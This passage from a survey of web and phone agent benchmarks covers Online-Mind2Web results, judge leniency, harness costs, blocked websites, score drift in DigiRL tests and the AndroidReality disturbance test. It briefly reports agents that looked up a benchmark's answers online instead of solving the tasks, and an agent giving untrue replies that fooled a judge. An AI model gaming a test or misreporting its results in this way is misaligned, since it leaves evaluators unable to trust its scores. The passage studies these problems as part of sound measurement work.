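| Medium | 6 to 10 | 143 | Find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month |
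| Hard | 11 or more | 74 | Find the cheapest hotel, flight and car package from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a child, with free breakfast and a spa |

Xue and colleagues promised that if a task stopped working, they would replace it with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but scores from different years may not be based on exactly the same tasks.

### Six agents in early 2025

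The researchers ran six agents on all 300 tasks. They started each run on a specified website and instructed the agent not to use Google Search. Human annotators judged all 1,800 runs using each task's instruction, the agent's actions and the screenshots.

| Agent | Model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Operator | OpenAI's own | 61.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3 |
| SeeAct | GPT-4o | 30.7 |
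| Browser Use | GPT-4o | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0 |
| Agent-E | GPT-4o | 28.0 |

Browser Use had the largest known drop. Its developers had claimed 89% on WebVoyager, according to Xue and colleagues' blog post about the study, but it scored 59 points lower here. OpenAI had reported 87% for Operator, which scored about 26 points lower.

Three of the five newer agents failed to beat SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. Xue and colleagues overstate this slightly when they write that the three agents "underperform" SeeAct, because the gaps are two to eight tasks out of 300 and chance could easily explain them.

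The researchers ran SeeAct's harness with a GPT-4o model from August 2024, so the agent they tested differed slightly from the 2024 agent. They used the same model for Browser Use and Agent-E, and these newer harnesses had no measurable advantage over SeeAct's on the test's tasks. The two agents that did much better than SeeAct both ran on newer models.

Operator may also have benefited from longer runs. The three GPT-4o agents were limited to 25 steps and Claude 3.7 to 50, while Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. On tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person. At that rate, a task that takes a person 11 steps would take Operator about 29, more than the GPT-4o agents were allowed. Some difficult tasks took it up to 44 minutes.

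### Why WebVoyager scores were higher

Xue and colleagues blame easy tasks, a narrow range of sites and a lenient judge. To test how easy the tasks were, they built a simple search agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the website. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

On 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, the same search agent succeeded 22% of the time. It completed nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Searching is therefore still a shortcut for many easy tasks in the new benchmark, which may be why the researchers told the six agents not to use Google.

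WebVoyager's judge probably raised the scores too, because it is easily misled by an agent's untrue replies. Xue and colleagues applied this judge to Browser Use's Online-Mind2Web runs, and its verdicts matched human verdicts 71.3% of the time. Even if every mismatch had been an undeserved pass, Browser Use's score would have risen only from 30% to about 59%. If the judge was no more lenient on WebVoyager's own tasks, it accounts for at most about half of the 59-point drop. WebVoyager's easier tasks and the access to web search probably account for much of the rest.

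The gap between the two benchmarks also depends on the agent. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training web agents on live sites and collects scores for many models on both tests. GPT-5 drops from 90.6% on WebVoyager to 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web, while Qwen3-VL-235B drops from 66.4% to 63.7%. The two benchmarks used different judges and the GPT-5 scores came from another team, so it is hard to tell why Qwen's score fell so little.

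### What makes a web task hard

The six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. Given the overall scores, the average works out to about 66% on easy tasks, 34% on medium tasks and 19% on hard tasks.

Task length accounts for much of the decline. If an agent completes 66% of four-step tasks and its errors are independent, it gets each step right about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would complete 44% of eight-step tasks and 26% of thirteen-step tasks. The actual averages are lower, perhaps because the steps in longer tasks are also harder, or because some agents reached their step limits.

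Filters and sorting caused 57.7% of Operator's errors, and wrong navigation caused 19.6%. In one task, Operator had to find used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 but set the filter to 2001 to 2012. In another, it failed to move a slider to the right arrival times for a flight. The weaker agents often didn't use the filters at all. Three of them typed the whole request into the search box when asked for the cheapest Samsung or LG monitor of a certain size and type.

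Some of these may count as errors only because the marking is strict. A person looking for a car from 2004 to 2012 could ignore the older ones, but someone who had asked an agent to filter them out would have reason to be annoyed.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 failed runs by their own, much smaller agent. In 27 of them, the agent lost track of a requirement, planned badly or lacked necessary knowledge, and in 13 it clicked on the wrong thing or missed a small control. Most of the other failures came from blocked or broken pages.

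Longer tasks are also harder on phones, as the AppSim-Bench results showed, but for different reasons. An Online-Mind2Web task usually stays on one site and involves one search with several exact conditions. The harder phone tests more often require the agent to carry information between apps or ask the user for details missing from the instruction.

Screen size probably matters as well. A shopping page on a desktop browser may show a dozen filters at once, and the agent has to set the right ones. On a phone, the needed option is more likely to be out of sight, like the "Food" category in AndroidWorld's expense app. Part of the contrast comes from how researchers design the tests, since a phone task could also require six filters.

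### How the harness changes score and cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran Online-Mind2Web with two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use, and a range of models. SeeAct works from screenshots, while Browser-Use is a general system for automating a browser. The full project, which included these tests, covered nine benchmarks and 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

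The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include costs, which most benchmark results omit. The table combines figures from the leaderboard's pages for *SeeAct*, *Browser-Use* and *Online Mind2Web*. The last column is the cost divided by the number of completed tasks.

| Harness | Model | Success (%) | Total cost | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SeeAct | GPT-5 | 42.3 | $171 | $1.35 |
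| Browser-Use | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | $1,577 | $13.14 |
| SeeAct | Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | $246 | $2.24 |
| SeeAct | Claude Sonnet 4, high reasoning | 36.7 | $326 | $2.97 |
| SeeAct | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | $5 | $0.06 |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for both, Browser-Use completed ten more tasks than SeeAct and cost more than six times as much. The 3.3-point gap in their scores is well within the margin of error, about 8 points for two scores of this size, but the difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance. Browser-Use presumably sent the model more text at each step, took more steps, or both.

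SeeAct with GPT-5 did slightly better than Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 at about a ninth of the cost. Both the model and the harness differed, so it's unclear which made the difference. When SeeAct ran on Claude, more reasoning raised its cost by a third without changing its score. Across the project, more reasoning lowered accuracy in most runs.

The harness also sets the step limit, which can greatly affect an agent's score. In the scores that Yang and colleagues collected, Gemini 3 Flash completed 34.8% of Online-Mind2Web with a 30-step limit and 44.8% with a 100-step limit. The model read a text tree of the page in both cases.

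Developers also choose what the harness keeps in the model's prompt. Yang and colleagues' normal harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning and short messages about what each action did, such as a note that a scroll didn't move the page. The agent trained with both completed 65.0% of the tasks, compared with 57.0% for a version trained without the messages and 41.3% for one trained without the earlier reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered the score by more than most of the gaps between models on this benchmark's leaderboards in 2025.

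### The leaders in 2026

Agents now complete nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* ranked Hark first among human-judged agents, with 97.7%. Yutori also develops web agents, and its own Navigator n1.5 was just behind Hark.

| Agent | Success (%) | Who judged the runs |
|---|---:|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7 | Careerflow's human reviewers |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3 | Careerflow and the benchmark's researchers |
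| Browser Use Cloud | 97 | The developer's own judge model |
| GPT-5.4, tested by OpenAI | 92.8 | Not published |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0 | Human reviewers |
| ACT-2, running GPT-5.4 | 57.3 | Human reviewers |

The company Careerflow checks runs for developers who want a place on the official leaderboard. According to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, several trained reviewers judge each run, and a further check settles disagreements. Developers pay $3,500 for all 300 tasks, and part of the fee goes to the research group behind the benchmark. Having developers pay for their own evaluation isn't ideal, but it is better than having them grade their own work.

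Hark leads Navigator by one task, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the judging. Yutori (2026) first scored Navigator n1.5 at 94.5% in an internal evaluation, and the outside reviewers raised this to 97.3%, a difference of about eight tasks. Careerflow also mentions an agent called Blink, whose developers report a perfect score after human evaluation, but Blink isn't on the leaderboard Careerflow reproduces.

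Navigator n1.5 completed 100% of the easy tasks and 96.1% of the hard ones. Hark completed all the easy and hard tasks and failed only a few medium ones. The extra steps in hard tasks no longer make much difference to how often these agents succeed.

Browser Use's 97% is harder to compare with the human-judged scores. Müller, who co-founded the company, had a coding agent repeatedly test and rewrite the harness. The biggest improvement came from letting the browsing agent write Python code to extract data from a page. Müller argues that a judge working from screenshots would treat such data as made up, because it may never have appeared on the screen. Müller therefore built a judge that can investigate a run for itself.

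The objection is reasonable, but it leaves the developer in control of both the agent and its grading. Müller reports adjusting the judge to match human verdicts and has published the prompts, results and judgments, so others can at least check them. The official rules in OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* instead call for WebJudge with o4-mini and exclude the agent's own statements from the evidence.

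Repeatedly rewriting the harness also risks fitting it to the test. Müller acknowledges this and describes rejecting many changes that helped only with particular tasks. The coding agent saw only a training portion of the tasks, but Müller doesn't say whether that portion included any from Online-Mind2Web.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web for an agent that used only screenshots. Human reviewers found that ACT-2, which another company built on the same model, completed 57.3% of the tasks. The two tests used different harnesses and probably different judging methods, so the 35-point gap can't be attributed to either difference. GPT-5.4 therefore has no single score on the benchmark.

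Agents on live sites may also be able to find the answers to a public benchmark online. In logs from four of their other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, instead of solving the task. Online-Mind2Web is less exposed to this problem because many of its tasks have no fixed answer and instead require the agent to show the right filters or page.

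### Counting runs that a website blocks

A website may refuse to load for an automated visitor, or show a CAPTCHA that the agent can't solve. Testers can count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or try to prevent the block. Suppose two agents attempt all 300 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed | 120 | 135 |
| Blocked | 60 | 15 |
| Failed for another reason | 120 | 150 |
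| Success rate with blocked runs as failures | 40% | 45% |
| Success rate without blocked runs | 50% | 47% |

Agent B is ahead if blocked runs count as failures, and Agent A is ahead if they don't. In general, if *b* is the share of runs that a site blocks,

rate without blocked runs = rate with them / (1 − *b*)

For Agent A, *b* is 0.2, and 40% divided by 0.8 is 50%.

A tester could also use a browser service that gets past the blocks, so that Agent A can attempt the other 60 tasks. If it completes half of them, as it does on the unblocked tasks, it scores 50% on the full set. If the protected sites are harder to use and it completes only a third, it scores 47%. Leaving out blocked runs therefore gives an accurate score only if the blocked tasks are about as hard as the others.

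Yang and colleagues use both approaches. Their official score of 67.0% comes from runs through a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps browser sessions stable. During training, they also tracked a success rate without the service, excluding tasks that ended in a blocked page or a lost connection. That rate rose to just over 50%.

The difference between these figures doesn't show how much blocking matters, because the two sets of runs used different judge models and the tested model chose its actions with some randomness only in the official runs. The official score also came from a judging method called AgentTrek, which agreed with people on only 66.9% of runs in Xue and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues ran it with o4-mini, which may agree with people more often, but their 67.0% still isn't comparable with the human-judged scores.

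Yang and colleagues inspected the 100 failed runs without the paid service and found that 51 failed because of CAPTCHAs, access restrictions or pages that didn't load. This is surprisingly high for a benchmark whose designers had removed heavily protected sites. Some sites have probably added protection since then, and others may have reacted to the browser Yang and colleagues used.

How to score a blocked run depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants a hotel booked gets nothing from a blocked run, so a test of a finished product should count it as a failure. A researcher comparing two models has more reason to leave it out, since a site usually blocks the browser or the network address rather than the model. But then someone has to decide which runs were blocked, and a developer could be tempted to count some doubtful failures as blocked.

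Müller criticizes companies that remove tasks they consider impossible, and counts all 300. This rule is stricter, but it probably lowers Browser Use's score less than its competitors' scores, because Browser Use also sells the service that Yang and colleagues used to avoid blocks. Developers could avoid most of the argument by publishing how many tasks their agent completed, how many a site blocked and how many failed for other reasons, along with any service they used to get past blocks.

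## Why the same live tasks give different scores

Blocked pages and other changes that a table of success rates doesn't show have also affected the live General and Web Shopping tasks. Three papers report very different live scores for the DigiRL agent. *DigiRL* (2024) reported 71.9% on General and 67.2% on Web Shopping. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.5% and 57.3%, while Zheng and colleagues (2025) reported 39.0% and 11.4%.

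The table also lists the other agents that appear in more than one of these papers. One version of DigiRL learned only from saved attempts, and the other also practised on live emulators.

| Success rate (%) | General: *DigiRL* | General: Bai and colleagues | General: Zheng and colleagues | Web Shopping: *DigiRL* | Web Shopping: Bai and colleagues | Web Shopping: Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
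| Auto-UI | 14.6 | 22.9 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 25.0 | 2.9 |
| CogAgent | 25.0 | copied | 39.0 | 38.5 | copied | 14.3 |
| DigiRL, saved attempts only | 62.8 | 59.0 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 47.6 | 14.3 |
| DigiRL, with live practice | 71.9 | 74.5 | 39.0 | 67.2 | 57.3 | 11.4 |

### Shops that block agents

*Digi-Q*, which shares several researchers with DigiRL, reuses DigiRL's tasks, step limits and judge model. Its agent learns entirely from saved attempts. A second model estimates how much each possible action would help finish the task, and the agent learns to imitate the best of 16 candidate actions for each screen. The researchers retrained DigiRL for comparison.

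Bai and colleagues blame the lower shopping scores mainly on two of the five shops. Newegg often blocked the agent, and Costco's site didn't accept the Enter key, which the agent uses to submit a search. They say neither problem occurred in the 2024 tests, but *DigiRL* lists temporary blocks after frequent visits among its causes of failure.

Newegg and Costco could account for the whole 10-point fall. If the 96 tasks are spread evenly over the five shops, about 38 of them involve these two. DigiRL's success rate on those tasks would need to drop from about 67% to 42%, with no change at the other three shops. A drop that stops short of zero is plausible, because Newegg didn't block every visit and a task such as "Go to costco.com" doesn't require a search on the site.

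The other DigiRL scores fit this explanation, since they suggest that whatever changed was specific to shopping. The agent did slightly better on General than in 2024. On the tasks it had practised, it scored 63.5% on General in both papers, while its Web Shopping score fell from 68.2% to 52.6%.

The errors that *Hi-Agent* found in the Web Shopping environment involved the same two shops, Newegg and Costco. Replacing them with eBay raised its agent's success rate from 68.8% to 91.2%. If the tasks were spread evenly across the shops and eBay was as easy as the others, the agent had completed about 35% of the tasks at Newegg and Costco.

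Two of the weaker agents don't fit so well. Auto-UI completed more shopping tasks in the later test, and so did the version of DigiRL trained only on saved attempts. Bai and colleagues collected a new set of saved attempts with a higher success rate, which may have helped that version of DigiRL. But they appear to have tested the same Auto-UI model as before, and it still completed seven more tasks on Web Shopping and eight more on General.

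Blocking could have lowered Auto-UI's score only slightly, because at a success rate of 18% it would have completed only about seven of the 38 tasks at Newegg and Costco. But its score rose, which blocking doesn't explain. Something else, such as a new version of the judge model or a change in the emulators, may have raised scores on both subsets. If so, blocking may have lowered DigiRL's score by more than the 10 points it fell.

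### Retraining the same method

The two papers also tested different versions of DigiRL, because the researchers retrained it. The amount of starting data changed only a little, but retraining could still produce a different agent because training involves chance and the agent encounters different pages each time it practises.

When Feng and colleagues retrained DigiRL with its official code, its scores varied by 5 to 6 points between runs. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of two or three runs each has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 10-point fall on Web Shopping could be partly or even entirely due to chance. *DigiRL* and *Digi-Q* report much smaller spreads, 1.5 and 3.1 points, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. Two or three runs are too few to tell which estimate of the spread is right.

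In Feng and colleagues' tests, by contrast, DigiRL scored 9 points below its 2024 result on General but only 3 points below on Web Shopping. Filtered behaviour cloning, a simpler method that imitates the agent's own successful attempts, scored 11 and 5 points lower, respectively. The similar drops suggest a shared cause, though the spread between runs makes this uncertain.

If shops had blocked every agent in 2025, the Web Shopping scores should have fallen furthest. Blocking may depend on the tester's network address or on how often the tester's emulators visit a site. The tasks may also have differed, since Feng and colleagues give an eBay search as an example and eBay isn't one of DigiRL's original five shops.

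### Scores of 39.0% and 11.4%

Zheng and colleagues describe their live test as aligned with DigiRL's, but they changed at least three things. They used GPT-4o as the judge instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, allowed 10 actions on both subsets, and removed duplicate tasks.

They don't state how many tasks remained, but every General score they report is a whole number of tasks out of 59, and every Web Shopping score is a whole number out of 35. For example, 23/59 is 38.98% and 4/35 is 11.43%. These totals are inferred, but seven agents' scores would be unlikely to fit them by chance.

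A test of 35 tasks gives an imprecise score, and the 95% confidence interval for 4 successes is about 4% to 26%. But even 26% is far below 57% or 67%, so the small sample can't explain the low score.

Halving DigiRL's 20-action limit on Web Shopping must have made the agent fail some tasks, but it can't by itself explain the fall from 67.2% to 11.4%. That would require 83% of DigiRL's successful attempts in 2024 to have taken at least 11 actions. Successful attempts would then have averaged at least 9.1 actions, even if the remaining 17% had taken none. They actually averaged 7.2 and 6.6 actions in the two training runs.

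In the new test, the DigiRL agent averaged 7.37 actions per shopping run, failures included. If there were 35 runs in total, at least seven of the 31 failed runs must have ended before the tenth action, so a higher action limit wouldn't have helped them. The agent may have stopped too early, whereas in DigiRL's own test the judge determined when to stop.

A stricter judge can't easily explain the gap either, because GPT-4o would have had to reject about five out of six real successes to lower the score from 67.2% to 11.4%.

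Harder tasks are more likely to have made a large difference. If Zheng and colleagues reused the SeeClick instructions from their recorded test, they would have included some tasks that DigiRL's test leaves out, those involving shopping carts or Amazon.

They may instead have started from DigiRL's own list, which seems slightly more likely because the SeeClick division should have had few duplicates left to remove. Removing duplicates from DigiRL's list would also make the test harder. There are only five shops, so the 96 tasks can include at most five different ones of the form "Go to walmart.com". The harder tasks also name a product, so they are less likely to repeat.

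The General results are harder to explain. The step limit was 10 in both tests, yet DigiRL's score fell by 33 points, while Auto-UI and CogAgent each gained 14. A stricter judge or a harder set of tasks should have lowered all three scores, so the cause must affect DigiRL more than the others.

The layout of the home screen may explain the difference. The tests in *Hi-Agent* suggest that DigiRL depends on Chrome's icon being in its usual place, and a slightly different emulator could have moved the icon. Or Zheng and colleagues may have tested an agent trained months earlier, since they don't mention retraining it when they describe the baselines.

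With scores this low, the paper's main result also depends on only a few tasks. The new agent, VEM, scored 42.4% on General, which the paper presents as an 8.7% improvement over DigiRL. On the inferred totals, VEM completed 25 tasks and DigiRL 23. On Web Shopping, VEM completed five and DigiRL four. The paper attributes the difference between DigiRL's two versions on Web Shopping to overfitting to simplified training scenarios, but that difference is also a single task. CogAgent, which DigiRL had beaten by 47 points on General in 2024, now tied with it. The test is too small to rank these agents, though it may show that they all beat GPT-4o, which completed no tasks.

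### An agent that lost ground in a week

Drift can affect scores much faster than the gap between these papers suggests. *DigiRL* trained an agent on attempts collected from 1 to 3 June 2024, then compared two copies of it on Web Shopping from 7 to 11 June. One copy stopped learning, while the other kept training on new attempts. The first copy's success rate gradually fell, while the other's held steady.

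The researchers attribute the decline to changes in websites and apps. Shops often change their pages, for example by adding a pop-up or moving the search box. An agent trained to tap particular places on particular pages can fail after a change that a person would barely notice.

This is only one agent over five days, and other causes are possible. DigiRL's emulators repeatedly visited the same five shops, which may have started to restrict them because of the traffic. The test itself would then have caused part of the decline. The copy that kept training could also have improved through practice even if the websites hadn't changed, so the frozen copy's decline is stronger evidence of drift than the gap between the two copies.

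Rerunning last year's saved model shows how useful that agent is today, but it may underestimate its training method, because the new agent has learned from current pages and the old one hasn't. To compare the methods fairly, researchers have to retrain the old agent on recent attempts, as Bai et al. and Feng et al. did.

### Comparing a new agent with an old score

When researchers test a new agent today and take the old agent's score from an earlier paper, the difference has two parts:

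apparent lead = (new agent now − old agent now) + (old agent now − old agent then)

The first part is the comparison they want. The second comes from changes in the test, or from retraining.

*Digi-Q* reports Web Shopping scores of 58.0% for Digi-Q and 57.3% for a retrained DigiRL, which had scored 67.2% in 2024. Digi-Q was 0.7 points ahead of the retrained DigiRL but 9.2 points behind the 2024 score, because DigiRL's own score had fallen by 9.9 points. Anyone who compared Digi-Q only with the 2024 score would have concluded that it was clearly worse, when the two methods were practically level.

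Bai and colleagues argue that old scores can still be a conservative test. They expect old methods to do worse now than in 2024 because shops have started to block agents. If a new agent beats an old published score under today's harder conditions, it should beat the old agent by even more in a direct comparison.

The argument works when the second part of the formula is negative. On Web Shopping, it was negative for DigiRL but positive for Auto-UI, whose score rose 7.3 points, from 17.7% to 25.0%. A new agent that scored 22% would be above Auto-UI's old score but below its new one. The argument doesn't apply to General, which doesn't include the blocked shops, and DigiRL scored 2.6 points higher there than in 2024.

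Even where the argument holds, it can only confirm that a higher-scoring new agent is better, not by how much. If the new agent scores below the old one, as Digi-Q did on Web Shopping, the comparison doesn't show which is better.

This doesn't undermine the main findings of *Digi-Q*. The paper reuses old scores only for CogAgent and the prompted GPT-4V and Gemini agents, and the Digi-Q agent led all of these by at least 19 points. The more important comparison is with DigiRL trained only on saved attempts, and the researchers tested both of those agents themselves. Digi-Q led by 12.2 points on General and 10.4 on Web Shopping, which the paper's summary reports as a 21.2% relative improvement.

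### Which scores later papers rerun

Later papers vary in how many earlier agents they rerun, and copying an old score instead can hide an improvement or exaggerate one. Feng and colleagues copied the 2024 scores of CogAgent and the prompted models, but retrained DigiRL and filtered behaviour cloning. Their agent scored 71.3% on General, 8.6 points above the retrained DigiRL. If they had copied DigiRL's published score of 71.9%, their agent would have appeared 0.6 points worse.

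*Hi-Agent* combines scores from two periods in one table. Its figures for Auto-UI and filtered behaviour cloning match those in *Digi-Q*, while its DigiRL figures match the 2024 paper. On the uncorrected Web Shopping tasks, the agent leads DigiRL by 1.6 points with the 2024 score but by 11.5 with the 2025 score. Neither comparison is clearly right, because the researchers didn't run DigiRL under their own conditions.

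Some papers quote the old results only as background. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes DigiRL as raising success on Android-in-the-Wild from 17.7% to 67.2%, without mentioning that these are the Web Shopping scores from 2024. This is harmless in a summary of earlier work, but it makes an old measurement look like a fixed property of the agent.

Researchers may also change a baseline when they rerun it. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) compares its agent with DigiRL-STR, a version of DigiRL that reuses past attempts differently. The researchers made this change to keep the training methods in their comparison consistent. This is a reasonable way to isolate one part of a method, but a result for DigiRL-STR isn't another measurement of the original DigiRL.

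### Making live scores easier to compare

The most direct remedy is to run all the agents in the same week. Ideally, testers would alternate between agents on each task, so that a change to a shop's website during the week affects all the agents equally.

The tests needn't take long. DigiRL's system collected 1.74 attempts a minute on 64 processors. At that speed, one agent would finish the 192 test tasks in just under two hours, and five agents could each run them three times in a little over a day. Retraining takes longer, because collecting the attempts for DigiRL's live practice would take nearly ten hours per training run. The extra visits may also lead to more blocking, and researchers can't rerun an agent whose underlying model is no longer available.

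Publishing full runs would let others see whether a failure came from a blocked page or a bad tap, and apply a new judge to old screenshots. Someone would first have to store the screenshots and remove any personal information. Old runs can't show how a new agent would have done on the same pages, so comparing agents still requires running them at the same time.

Even a list of which tasks each agent completed would help, because similar totals can hide large differences. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents with changing first-person context, one model completed 83 of 200 tasks in one setting and 82 in another, but its result changed on 53 tasks. It must have completed 27 tasks only in the first setting and 26 only in the second.

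Task-by-task results also make comparisons more precise. Suppose agent A completes 15 tasks that agent B fails, B completes 5 that A fails, and their results agree on the other 76. Then

difference = (15 − 5) / 96 = 10.4 points

and its standard error is

√(15 + 5 − (15 − 5)² / 96) / 96 ≈ 4.5 points

The 95% margin is about 9 points either way. If only the two totals were available, and both agents completed around half of the tasks, the margin would be about 14 points. Narrowing it takes almost no extra work if the agents ran the same tasks.

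Dates are also easy to publish, but they are currently unreliable. Bai and colleagues date the old evaluations they reuse to March 2024, but *DigiRL* gives 11 June 2024 for the versions of GPT and Gemini it used. A useful record would list the date of each run, the exact tasks, the versions of the judge and emulator, and the region the phone connected from.

Testers also have to decide what to do with dead tasks, such as searches on a shopping site that now blocks the agent. Keeping them lowers every score and can hide differences between good agents. Replacing them keeps the test useful but makes the scores no longer comparable with older results, as with the switch to eBay in *Hi-Agent*. Researchers who have task-by-task results can preserve some of the comparison by also reporting scores on the tasks common to both lists. A short script that tries a search on each site before every test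 could identify dead tasks, though a site might treat the script differently from the agent.

### Disturbing a stable test on purpose

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) instead avoids live websites and adds problems deliberately. It leaves AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and their checking programs unchanged, but software between the agent and the emulator introduces one of 24 types of disturbance.

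Some of these change how the screen looks, for example by enlarging the text by 35%, switching to a dark theme or turning the phone sideways. Others interfere with the agent's actions. One gives each action an 8% chance of having no effect, and another gives each action a 15% chance of a 1.5-second delay. The rest interrupt the task, for example with an advertisement, a permission request or a message notification.

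Each task has one fixed disturbance, with fixed random choices, so it is the same for every agent. Liu and colleagues ran each combination once. They allowed 20 times as many actions as a person needs, far more than AndroidWorld's usual limit, so that agents had time to recover.

| Success rate (%) | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Drop (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8 | 48.3 | 15.5 |
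| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7 | 41.8 | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7 | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1 | 29.7 | 13.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9 | 37.1 | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7 | 43.1 | 24.6 |

These drops are much larger than the 2 to 3 points by which AndroidWorld scores varied between runs in Lee and colleagues' tests. GUI-Owl-7B ranked third without disturbances and first with them, though the order of the models is less certain with one run each.

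The paper reports drops of 13 to 36 points for eight models. For the two not in the table, UI-TARS-7B-SFT and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the researchers copied the undisturbed scores from the developers' paper. The two models' scores for the three kinds of disturbance imply overall drops of about 7 and 37 points, the smallest and largest of the eight. The 7-point drop falls outside the reported range. Because the undisturbed scores were copied, differences in harness or step limit may account for some of these extremes.

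Message notifications reduced the average success rate of the six GUI-Owl models the most, from 73% to 13%. A compact display reduced it from 59% to 13%, and a temporarily frozen screen from 69% to 47%. These figures are rough because each type of disturbance affects only a few tasks, and the notification scores are consistent with there being only five.

In the recorded runs, some agents kept tapping where a button would normally have been after a layout changed, sometimes dozens of times. When asked to record an audio clip, GUI-Owl-32B responded to a security pop-up by opening the security settings and never returned to the recording. Other agents closed a pop-up correctly but then lost track of the task.

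A test like this makes disturbances repeatable, but its designers choose which ones occur and how often. Every disturbed run in AndroidReality has one type of disturbance, while a real phone may have none for an hour and then two at once, so the scores from these runs don't estimate success on ordinary phones. The test also leaves out much of what affected DigiRL, such as a shop website that blocks automated visitors. Most of the effort goes into building each disturbance and running every agent twice.

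Liu and colleagues also tried to help GUI-Owl-7B recover. Before each action, the model checked whether it was repeating itself, whether its last action had worked, whether something was blocking the screen and whether it was still working on the task. The checks reduced failed tasks from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The gap between the two conditions narrowed only from 16 tasks to 15, so the checks seem to have made the agent better in general rather than less sensitive to disturbance.
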